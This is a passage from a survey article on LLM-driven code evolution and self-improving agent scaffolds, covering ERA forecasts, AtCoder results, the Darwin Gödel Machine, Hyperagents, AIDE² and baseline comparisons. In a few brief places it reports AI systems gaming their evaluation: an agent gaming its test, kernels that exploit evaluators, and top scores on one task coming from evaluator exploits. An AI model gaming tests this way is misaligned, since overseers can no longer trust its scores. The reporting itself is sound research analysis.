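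They then asked for many more methods, including combinations of every pair from a set of 11. Of the 87 methods, 40 beat every entry on the public leaderboard. Picking the best of 87 on the benchmark somewhat inflates the 14%, but luck in that selection can't easily explain why 40 methods beat the leaderboard.

The human methods were at a disadvantage because ERA's prompt included the code for the benchmark's 13 measures and the search optimised them directly, while biologists generally write such tools for broader use. A specialist who spent a week tuning for the same measures might also have ranked higher. Aygün and colleagues partly addressed this by tuning the settings of the original methods, and ERA's versions still did better. Other scientists can examine the results because Google Research's *ERA* repository includes the system's code and programs it generated.

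Another public leaderboard, GIFT-Eval, tests general forecasting methods on 28 datasets. Using a separate program for each dataset, ERA beat every entry listed on 18 May 2025. But the leaderboard gets about four new entries a month, so such a lead can soon be out of date.

### Forecasting hospital admissions

ERA's most publicised result, on COVID-19 forecasts, turned out to depend on an unfair advantage. Every week, expert teams send the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecasts of hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. The CDC combines them into an ensemble that usually beats any single team's forecast. Each forecast gives a range of possible values, and its error score rises if the range misses the true number or is needlessly wide.

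Aygün and colleagues tested ERA retrospectively on the 2024–25 season. For each week, it chose a model using the previous six weeks. Its average error was 25.9, 11% lower than the CDC ensemble's 29.1.

But hospitals often report late or correct their numbers, so the figures available at the end of a season differ from those the teams saw at the time. ERA used the corrected figures. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained ERA's forecasts and sorted them by how much the latest figure changed after the human teams used it. In the table, a value of 1 means ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate, and lower values mean ERA was more accurate.

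| Later change in the latest figure | ERA's error divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| over 25% | 0.69 |

ERA had no advantage where the figures had barely changed. The nine forecasts with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of its total lead. Bracher and Funk conclude that the corrected data explain nearly all of the gain. They sorted existing forecasts and didn't rerun ERA on the original data, so the middle rows could still include a small real advantage. They still call it impressive that ERA matched the ensemble.

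A better test came in the 2025–26 season, when Google submitted weekly forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (another respiratory virus) before anyone knew the outcomes. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of machine-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensemble. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) adds that the ensemble of machine-written models had the best average accuracy of any entrant for all three diseases.

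This result doesn't confirm the earlier 11%, because Google had switched from choosing one model to combining several, and rankings vary from season to season. It is also not fully independent. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician who consulted on the project and co-wrote the paper, runs the influenza and COVID-19 leaderboards, according to Google Research (2026). RSV had no public leaderboard in April, so Google relied on its own analysis. But forecasts submitted in advance could not have used leaked future data, and Bracher and Funk, who had found the flaw in the earlier test, call the live performance convincing.

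### Programming contests with hidden tests

The most direct comparisons with experts come from AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests. In its heuristic contests, entrants write programs to score as highly as possible on the same optimisation problem, for which no perfect solution is practical. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the ranking shown during the most recent final was provisional, and a held-out test of each entrant's last valid program determined the final ranking.

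Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, enters its ALE-Agent in the regular contests. ALE-Agent writes many programs in parallel, keeps the best, and uses a summary of what it has learned to write more, so it closely resembles code evolution. It came 21st out of about 1,000 in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. In December 2025 it won a four-hour contest with 804 participants, at a cost of about $1,300.

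That contest was about planning production with machines that make apples and machines that make other machines. The organisers expected entrants to compare broad plans first and then refine the best ones. ALE-Agent instead kept rebuilding large parts of a single plan, which helped it escape plans that small changes couldn't improve. It also gave machines some value before they started working. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, told Sakana AI that he hadn't anticipated such a clever search method, but thought people were still better at the careful reasoning needed to make a good first plan.

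ALE-Agent won narrowly. Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)* lists scores that put it 0.08% ahead of the best human, about the same as the gap between the top two humans. Its rating over all its contests would have placed it only 66th among active entrants.

OpenAI has also competed at a higher level, in the annual finals for the world's top contestants. In 2025 its system came second in the heuristic final after ten hours, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee, won. In July 2026 OpenAI easily won the two-day final, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour humans. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding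 competition* (2026).

OpenAI sponsored the 2026 event, but AtCoder set the problem and ran the tests. It is less clear whether the win is evidence for code evolution. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher described the system only as a model with a small amount of extra software for using more computing power during the contest. That software might keep and rewrite a population of programs, or it might do something simpler.

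In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested search methods on past contests, including ten held between April and September 2026, after their language model's training data ended. They scored each program against the best result from any of their own searches, so their results on those ten contests compare AI methods with one another, not with the human entrants.

### Who had equal time and tools?

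Only the live forecasts and the AtCoder contests gave experts the same task, information and deadline as the AI system. The other comparisons were with work that people had already finished.

| Result | Compared with | Who measured it | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's and its customers' software | programs already in use | Google or the customer | no, the data and old programs are private |
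| Computer systems | published algorithms, or a simpler substitute where none existed | the researchers who ran the search | mostly |
| Single-cell data | published methods | Google, on a public benchmark | yes |
| COVID-19, 2024–25 | expert forecasts made with less accurate data | Google, then Bracher and Funk | yes |
| Three diseases, 2025–26 | expert forecasts made at the same time | a project consultant's leaderboards and Google | no, but others can enter future seasons |
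| AtCoder contests | human contestants | AtCoder | no, but AI systems can enter new contests |

Even in the live comparisons, ALE-Agent and the human contestants had the same amount of time but different tools. ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to language models in four hours, or one every three seconds, which is faster than any person can try ideas. A contest against an expert with the same models and the same $1,300 would show whether ALE-Agent searches better than a specialist. The December contest didn't test this, but it's still important because it showed that a company could beat 804 people in an afternoon with $1,300 and no human contestant.

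## Can a population of AI agents improve the agents' own code?

Code evolution can also be applied to the code of AI agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the code that prompts the model, gives it tools and directs its work. A better scaffold can help the same model complete more tasks. If those tasks involve programming, the agent may also become better at rewriting its own scaffold, and each new version could then write a better one.

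Population-based searches over agents' own code have produced agents that match or beat some hand-built ones. Nobody has yet shown that progress speeds up as the agents improve.

### From proof to testing

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it will meet its goal. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the machine may also rewrite the part of itself that searches for proofs.

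Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help one model and hinder another, and the only realistic way to find out is to try it. The paper's system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), therefore tests changes on programming tasks instead of requiring a proof.

Programs were modifying themselves without proofs long before the DGM. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb, but it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove bad rules, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In the DGM, an evaluator does this job.

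### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and view or overwrite files. It then produces 80 new agents by repeating these steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents that solve many tasks and have few children.
2. Have a language model read the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and propose one general improvement.
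3. Have the parent make this change to its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Store the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agents can't change the rule for picking parents. It has the same form as ShinkaEvolve's, but it compares each agent's score with a fixed 50% instead of the median. An agent that solves half of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth, if neither has children. Once the better agent has nine working children and the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be picked.

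Zhang and colleagues had a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnose the parent agent's failures because it reasoned better than the others available. o1 was also given the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have suggested building the answers into the agent. The researchers inspected the changes and found no sign of this, although an agent did game its test in a separate experiment.

### Gains on two coding benchmarks

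Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real Python projects. Polyglot mostly tests whether it can write new code, in languages including C++, Rust and Python. The language models stayed the same throughout each run, so any improvement came from the scaffold.

The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark gain is more reliable, because picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the winning score.

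The changes were practical. The starting agent had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, but its descendants could replace a short piece of text. They could also make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three weaker versions. In one, the starting agent made all the changes, so agents never modified themselves. Another had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. The third kept the archive but always picked the top scorer as the parent.

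| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always picks the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad change made every later improvement harder. Keeping weaker agents also helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

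The versions in these comparisons didn't cost the same to run. A SWE-bench run of the full DGM took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the versions without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Extra money might not have helped the version without self-modification, because its progress had slowed early. The full DGM was fairly consistent on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the paper gives only one score for each weaker version.

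The SWE-bench scaffold also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting scaffold, and with o3-mini 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. The Polyglot scaffold, which had evolved with o3-mini, hardly helped other models, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but most of the Polyglot gain seems to have depended on o3-mini.

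The scaffolds also transferred between benchmarks, again unevenly. The one evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the starting scaffold's 14.2%. The one evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting scaffold.

All of these scores are now dated. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The DGM's gain is still meaningful, since the starting and evolved agents used the same model and faced the same tests. Polyglot was less likely to be in the models' training data, and researchers still used it in 2026 as a cheap way to compare new systems with the DGM.

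### Choosing better parents

The DGM is based on the assumption that high-scoring agents will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's score often doesn't match its potential for self-improvement. For example, an agent that solves 40% of tasks may have children that all do worse, while one that solves 30% may have a child that solves 50%.

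Their system therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It pools the clade's test results and picks parents by Thompson sampling, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). For each agent, it draws a random number from the range of success rates that fit its clade's results, and it picks the agent with the highest number. Suppose one clade has passed 60 of 100 tests and another has passed 6 of 10. Their averages are equal, but the second clade's true success rate is much less certain, so its number will sometimes be much higher. The search therefore keeps trying agents whose potential is still unclear.

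Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of each clade would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. A real search can only estimate these values from the descendants it has already tested.

### Letting agents edit the rewriting procedure

Another limitation of the DGM is that its agents can improve at carrying out changes but not at deciding what to change. People wrote the procedure for deciding, which is fixed and designed for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that agents can edit. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does a task and another that rewrites agents, including itself. People still fixed the evaluator and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents.

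Hyperagents showed no clear difference from the DGM on coding. Hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the DGM had reached 30.7% from a higher starting score.

The differences were larger on two other tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the score that a simulated four-legged robot learns to maximise. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median held-out scores from five runs of each search and the scores of hand-built solutions.

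| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed rewriting procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hand-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros understate how capable the other versions were. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early progress was just learning the right format. The DGM that people had adapted to each task is a more informative comparison. Hyperagents scored higher than it on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant.

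Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. They had hyperagents evolved on these two tasks build graders for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, with the rewriting procedure held fixed. After 50 steps the best graders had a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 when the search began with the original hyperagent. Transferring only the evolved rewriting procedure gave 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task code gave 0.100. Most of the gain therefore came from the rewriting procedure, which by then recorded scores and kept notes. One note described an early paper reviewer as too harsh and a later one as better balanced, and suggested combining them.

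This advantage mostly disappeared by the end of a longer search. When the procedure could keep changing for 200 steps, the evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original one reached 0.610, but the difference wasn't significant. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE² and its eight-day run

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that uses one search to design a better one. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed dollar budget to improve a program for each of several tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data withheld from the research agent.

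Unlike the DGM, AIDE² used a hand-built agent to make all the changes in its main run and always edited the best research agent so far, without an archive of alternative parents. One rejected rewrite gave the research agent island populations, with migration and crossover. It scored 0.021 below the agent it was meant to replace, though a single noisy test is weak evidence against islands.

AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the hand-built agent's 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The hidden data affected which rewrites were accepted, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a score had scored higher than the current agent on the visible data.

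The final agent works in five styles, such as conservative changes or aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different style on its best program. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full record that the starting agent read. This made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark, which left more money for trying programs. Another new rule was meant to keep the agent from choosing programs that scored well by luck, but it never changed a choice in the held-out tests.

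Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks they had not used in the search. The table shows average scores and standard errors, and higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past AtCoder contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
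| Machine-learning research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly beat the hand-built agent on the AtCoder contests, where the hand-built agent did no better than the stripped-down starting agent. The final and hand-built agents were about equal on both machine-learning benchmarks. The weather result is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from three runs on a single task and the hand-built agent's results varied widely.

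The final agent was also less prone to evaluator exploits. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents for faster kernels and checked whether the speedups held up in a real training program. The starting agent's kernels crashed or lost most of their speedup in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the hand-built one. The final and hand-built agents differed by only three cases.

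All the agents had equal budgets in these tests, but Xu and colleagues point out that the budgets don't count the eight-day run. They also don't count the two years Weco spent developing the hand-built agent. Xu and colleagues' own search, FlashEvolve, also builds on its best program and switches to a different approach when it gets stuck, but it does so using simple rules that people wrote.

The most direct test of acceleration was inconclusive. Srikanth and colleagues compared an evolved agent from halfway through the run with the hand-built agent, using each to run the outer loop three times. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent got near its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review from November, similarly concludes that existing studies have not yet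 turned progress on research tasks into sustained gains in research ability.

### A test against majority voting

A scaffold can score best in a search and still be worse than something very simple. Gideoni and colleagues showed this by comparing ShinkaEvolve, best-of-*N* and ADAS, an earlier system in which a fixed agent designs other agents. Each method designed scaffolds for a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and picked the one that scored best on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The researchers then tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 contest, which took place after the model's training data ended.

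The simple alternative was to ask the model the same question five or ten times and take the most common answer. This majority vote beat all three chosen scaffolds on the 2025 questions. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two contests, while majority voting's fell by about 5%. The new questions were probably harder, but that doesn't explain the scaffolds' larger drop.

Luck was a major cause. Each contest has 30 questions, and the searches ran each scaffold on them only three times to score it. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the same 2024 questions, their scores fell. The more careful measurements also showed no real difference between ShinkaEvolve and best-of-*N*. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the best-of-*N* scaffold in a single run.

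When the researchers retested the top scorers more times before choosing, best-of-*N* found a better scaffold. It performed about as well as a majority vote of ten, which takes a few lines of code.

This experiment leaves open whether evolved scaffolds help with larger jobs. AIME answers are whole numbers, so votes are easy to count, but two correct fixes to a software project rarely look the same. The DGM's best agents dealt with this by having a model choose among several attempts. None of the three methods in the AIME test modified its own code, so the results concern the choice of scaffolds and not self-improvement.

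### Better than the best hand-built agents?

Evolved agents have beaten good hand-built agents, but they haven't clearly beaten the best ones. The DGM's SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, and worse than the leading commercial agents. On Polyglot, the DGM's agent easily beat Aider, a coding agent that people had been developing and testing on that benchmark for over a year. Huxley-Gödel Machine claims only "human-level" development of coding agents in its subtitle.

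Hyperagents started from the code of a published grader of olympiad solutions and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The gain is useful but builds on the human design.

The evidence for AIDE² is the strongest because it comes from four outside benchmarks. AIDE² was compared with Weco's own hand-built agent, which had scored higher than six other agents on the machine-learning research benchmark. However, the margins over those six were small compared with the noise, and Weco left out the agent that the benchmark's creators designed. The results therefore show that AIDE² can beat a good hand-built agent on some tasks, but not that it beats the best one available.

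The papers on the DGM, Hyperagents and AIDE² don't report a scientific discovery. The AIDE² agents improved a physics-based weather model, but Srikanth and colleagues measured the gain against the model's original code, not against the best published forecasts.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) introduces the closest case, a system for designing optimisation algorithms. One agent edits itself and a second agent, and the second edits an algorithm in which a neural network guides an evolutionary search. After 100 steps, the system had produced algorithms that beat recent human-designed ones of the same type on three sets of standard test problems. That could count as a discovery in computer science, but the gain was measured on artificial problems. Ordinary code evolution has also found better algorithms, so the gain can be attributed to self-editing only if the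 system does worse without it.

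## How much of the success is due to evolution?

A new record doesn't by itself show that evolution was needed to find it. In tests with equal budgets, revising earlier programs usually beats generating each program independently. But keeping a population has seldom beaten repeatedly revising a single program. How people pose the problem sometimes matters more than which search method they use.

Developers rarely run such tests. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking software. None came with an equal-budget comparison against random search or a search that always restarts from the initial program.

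### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two baselines on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The first, best-of-*N*, used 2,000 programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote independently. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, wrote programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt included three programs from the previous batch, with their scores. The method picked these three at random from the programs that had run successfully, regardless of score. Each trial started from scratch and ran for ten batches, so six trials produced 1,200 programs.

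ShinkaEvolve used models from the same Gemini family and ran for 500 to 800 generations for its $20. All three methods received the same prompts, which contained little mathematical advice. The table also lists AlphaEvolve's published values for reference.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Best-of-*N* | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
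| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spacing of 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
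| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, best-of-*N* beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while conditioned sampling won four and lost three. Conditioned sampling therefore did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, and best-of-*N* did somewhat worse. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem because of the cost, so a few of these results could easily change with another run.

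AlphaEvolve found better values than all three methods on five of the nine problems, and the gap is very large for the kissing number. This might be evidence that a more sophisticated search helps. But AlphaEvolve's prompts also contained more expert knowledge, and its budget, which Google hasn't disclosed, was probably much larger than $20.

The baselines also did well outside mathematics. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a search method designed for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions, with 24 hours for each. Best-of-*N* beat it on only two. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. But each method wrote just 50 programs per problem in that test, which leaves few chances for improvements to build on one another.

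### Forty contest problems at 600,000 tokens each

Xu and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered comparison on 40 problems from past AtCoder contests. They gave each search 600,000 tokens per problem, or about four dollars' worth of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every call to the model counted towards the budget, even if it produced no program. The searches received their results on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score. Each search ran three times.

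| Search | How it uses earlier programs | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | picks parents and examples from an archive | 27 | 1402 |
| Best-of-*N* | not at all | 96 | 1426 |
| AIDE | keeps a tree of programs and extends the best | 47 | 1429 |
| Sequential refinement | revises one program throughout | 36 | 1458 |
| FlashEvolve | revises in short bursts, usually starting from the best program | 41 | 1542 |
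| Independent refinement | revises a program for six turns, then starts afresh | 54 | 1560 |

ShinkaEvolve scored 140 points below FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' own method, and 158 below independent refinement. Best-of-*N* also trailed both methods by more than 110 points. In a later batch with 50 public cases and slightly more lenient scoring, OpenEvolve finished about 200 points behind FlashEvolve and independent refinement.

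The archive puts a search at a disadvantage because the model has to read the stored programs again in every prompt. Suppose the problem statement takes 3,000 tokens and each program takes 4,000. A best-of-*N* call then uses 7,000 tokens, so 600,000 tokens are enough for 85 programs. Revising a program means reading it as well, which raises the total to 11,000 tokens per call and allows only 54 programs. Adding two more programs from an archive raises it to 19,000 tokens and allows only 31. In the real test, archived examples filled 46% of ShinkaEvolve's prompts for changing a program, and a fifth of those calls produced nothing that could be tested.

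The number of programs tested doesn't fully explain the results. Best-of-*N* tested the most programs and still lost to both leading methods, since it never corrected a mistake. In a separate test, ShinkaEvolve had double the budget and tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve had tested with the normal budget. ShinkaEvolve still scored 108 points lower, so it also gained less from each program.

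The comparison also depends on how the budget is measured. Xu and colleagues counted all tokens equally, but model providers charge less for reading a token than for writing one. On the ten problems for which they give costs, 600,000 tokens cost $3.56 for one version of ShinkaEvolve, $4.42 for FlashEvolve and $6.11 for best-of-*N*. A budget in dollars would have allowed ShinkaEvolve more programs and best-of-*N* fewer. It probably wouldn't have put ShinkaEvolve ahead of FlashEvolve, given the result with twice the tokens. A time limit would favour best-of-*N*, because its calls can run in parallel. In Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical tests, both baselines finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

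There are reasons to be cautious about the 140 points. Xu and colleagues adapted ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve themselves, using one language model instead of a mix. They also made each system write its own starting program within the budget, although users normally supply a working one. On one problem, this used 279,000 tokens before evolution began.

FlashEvolve's advantage over best-of-*N* is also less general than its advantage over ShinkaEvolve. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 36 other optimisation problems and on ten contests held after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. FlashEvolve clearly beat ShinkaEvolve on both sets, but its leads over best-of-*N* were too small to rule out chance, contrary to the registered prediction. The results also depended on the model. On the original 40 problems, independent refinement beat best-of-*N* by 78 points with GPT-5.2, while with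 Gemini 3 Flash all the searches finished within 42 points of one another.

### Rankings that change with the number of runs

Most papers compare methods after one to three runs, but more runs can change which method scores best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each, for 200 steps per run, on five tasks. The methods were OpenEvolve, EvoX, which also evolves its rule for picking programs, and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. All three used GPT-5 mini. The researchers used the recorded scores to calculate the best result a user could expect from a given number of runs and steps. The table shows three of the tasks. Higher scores are better, and the leader is in bold.

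| Task | Runs | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data between clouds (×1,000) | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | **1.50** |
| | 40 | **1.82** | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Smallest triangle (×100) | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | **3.039** |
| | 40 | **3.523** | 3.388 | 3.498 |
| Circle packing | 1 | **2.6141** | 2.5472 | 2.6137 |
| | 40 | **2.6360** | 2.6234 | 2.6358 |

On the cloud task, EvoX was the worst method to run once but the best to run 40 times. This can happen when a method's results vary widely. Suppose one method averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10. The first will usually score higher if each is run once. But if the results follow a bell curve, the best of 40 runs is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above average, which is about 54 for the first method and 62 for the second.

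The 40-run rankings are uncertain because each method had only 40 runs and was scored by its best one, so a single lucky run could decide the order. On another task, the highest scores came from exploiting the evaluator.

Oved and colleagues also found that the best way to divide a fixed budget into runs depends on the method. With about 800 model proposals for a task that places AI models on chips, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. A test that gave both methods the same split could therefore have favoured either one, depending on the split. Gideoni and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, because ShinkaEvolve spent its whole $20 on one run while conditioned sampling restarted up to five times.

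### Does building on earlier programs help?

In the AlphaEvolve paper, Novikov and colleagues tested the contribution of evolution by comparing the full system with a version that gave the language model the same initial program every time. The version without evolution did much worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Removing background information from the prompts also worsened the results, as did using only a small language model on matrix multiplication.

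This is good evidence that AlphaEvolve benefits from building on earlier programs. It doesn't show that AlphaEvolve needs a population, because the researchers didn't test a version that kept only the best program.

Beck and colleagues did test such a method, Hill Sampling, the single-program search that produced their record packing of 26 circles. They argue that Gideoni and colleagues' results don't show that a simple method is enough, because the baselines didn't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any area. They compared Hill Sampling with repeated rewriting of the original program, using the same number of model calls and three runs per method. Hill Sampling did better on circle packing and on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. On sums and differences of sets, the two did about equally well.

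Yang and Shi's experiments help explain why revision works. In 1,750 runs on nine tasks, Yang and Shi varied whether a language model revised the best version so far or always went back to the original, and what feedback the model received. Most tasks involved improving a prompt, and two involved improving a short program. One program began as a four-line function that converted durations such as "90s" into seconds. The model had to extend it to other formats, such as "1h 30m", using cases where the function failed. The model received up to four failures at a time and could make 11 revisions.

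The final function was right on 56% of held-out cases when the model always revised the original function, and on 96% when it revised the best version so far. The list of failures given to the model contained the same four cases each time it revised the original, but when it revised the best version, cases in a format that had been handled dropped off the list and new ones took their place.

Building on the best version instead of starting over each time raised accuracy by 24 percentage points with GPT-4.1 mini, averaged over seven tasks and four kinds of feedback. On five of those tasks, it added 22 points with Claude Haiku 5.5. Using a stronger model to write the revisions didn't make up for starting over. Yang and Shi acknowledge that their setup favours methods that accumulate rules, since most of the tasks had hidden rules that the model could learn only from feedback. On two tasks where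 the model already did well without feedback, building on earlier versions made almost no difference.

Feedback also helps the model repair programs in Xu and colleagues' contest problems. With detailed error reports, independent refinement turned a partly failing program into a fully valid one on the next turn 52% of the time, compared with 36% with only the total score and the number of valid cases. The final scores fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance.

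### One program or many?

Populations are meant to keep a search from getting stuck, as simple searches sometimes do. On one of the 40 contest problems, FlashEvolve scored zero in half of its 18 runs. In each of those nine runs, the first program it kept as its best passed none of the public cases. Later programs that also failed only tied with it, so the search kept returning to it. Sequential refinement, which never cut its attempts short, found many valid programs for the same problem.

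The full Darwin Gödel Machine beat a version that always picked the top scorer as the parent, which is further evidence that keeping alternatives helps.

Beck and colleagues found the opposite when they made Hill Sampling more complex on Erdős's problem. They tried keeping several top programs, adding random or unusually different ones, showing the model several programs together, and running 64 separate subpopulations. None of these gave a significant advantage, and all of them lowered the average result. This is the most direct test of a population against a single program, but it covers only one problem, which they chose for their widest comparison because it needed the fewest rounds. A population may therefore have had little time to help.

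It is also unclear how carefully a search should choose the programs it shows the model. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested three versions of an AlphaEvolve-style search. Hiding the scores but still showing the best programs made little difference. Showing randomly chosen programs with their scores made performance collapse. Yet conditioned sampling, which also picks programs at random, was competitive with ShinkaEvolve. One possible reason is that it drew only on the latest batch and excluded programs that had failed to run, so it still did some selection.

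*CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, credits the system's results to how its components work together rather than to any one of them. This may be true of that system, but simpler methods do well without most of those components.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evolution. Hill Sampling has no archive, islands or crossover, but it makes many variants and keeps the best. Beck and colleagues themselves call it a simple evolutionary algorithm. If evolution means repeated variation and selection, it clearly contributes to many of the results. There is much less evidence that more elaborate ways of managing a population add anything.

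### Changing the problem

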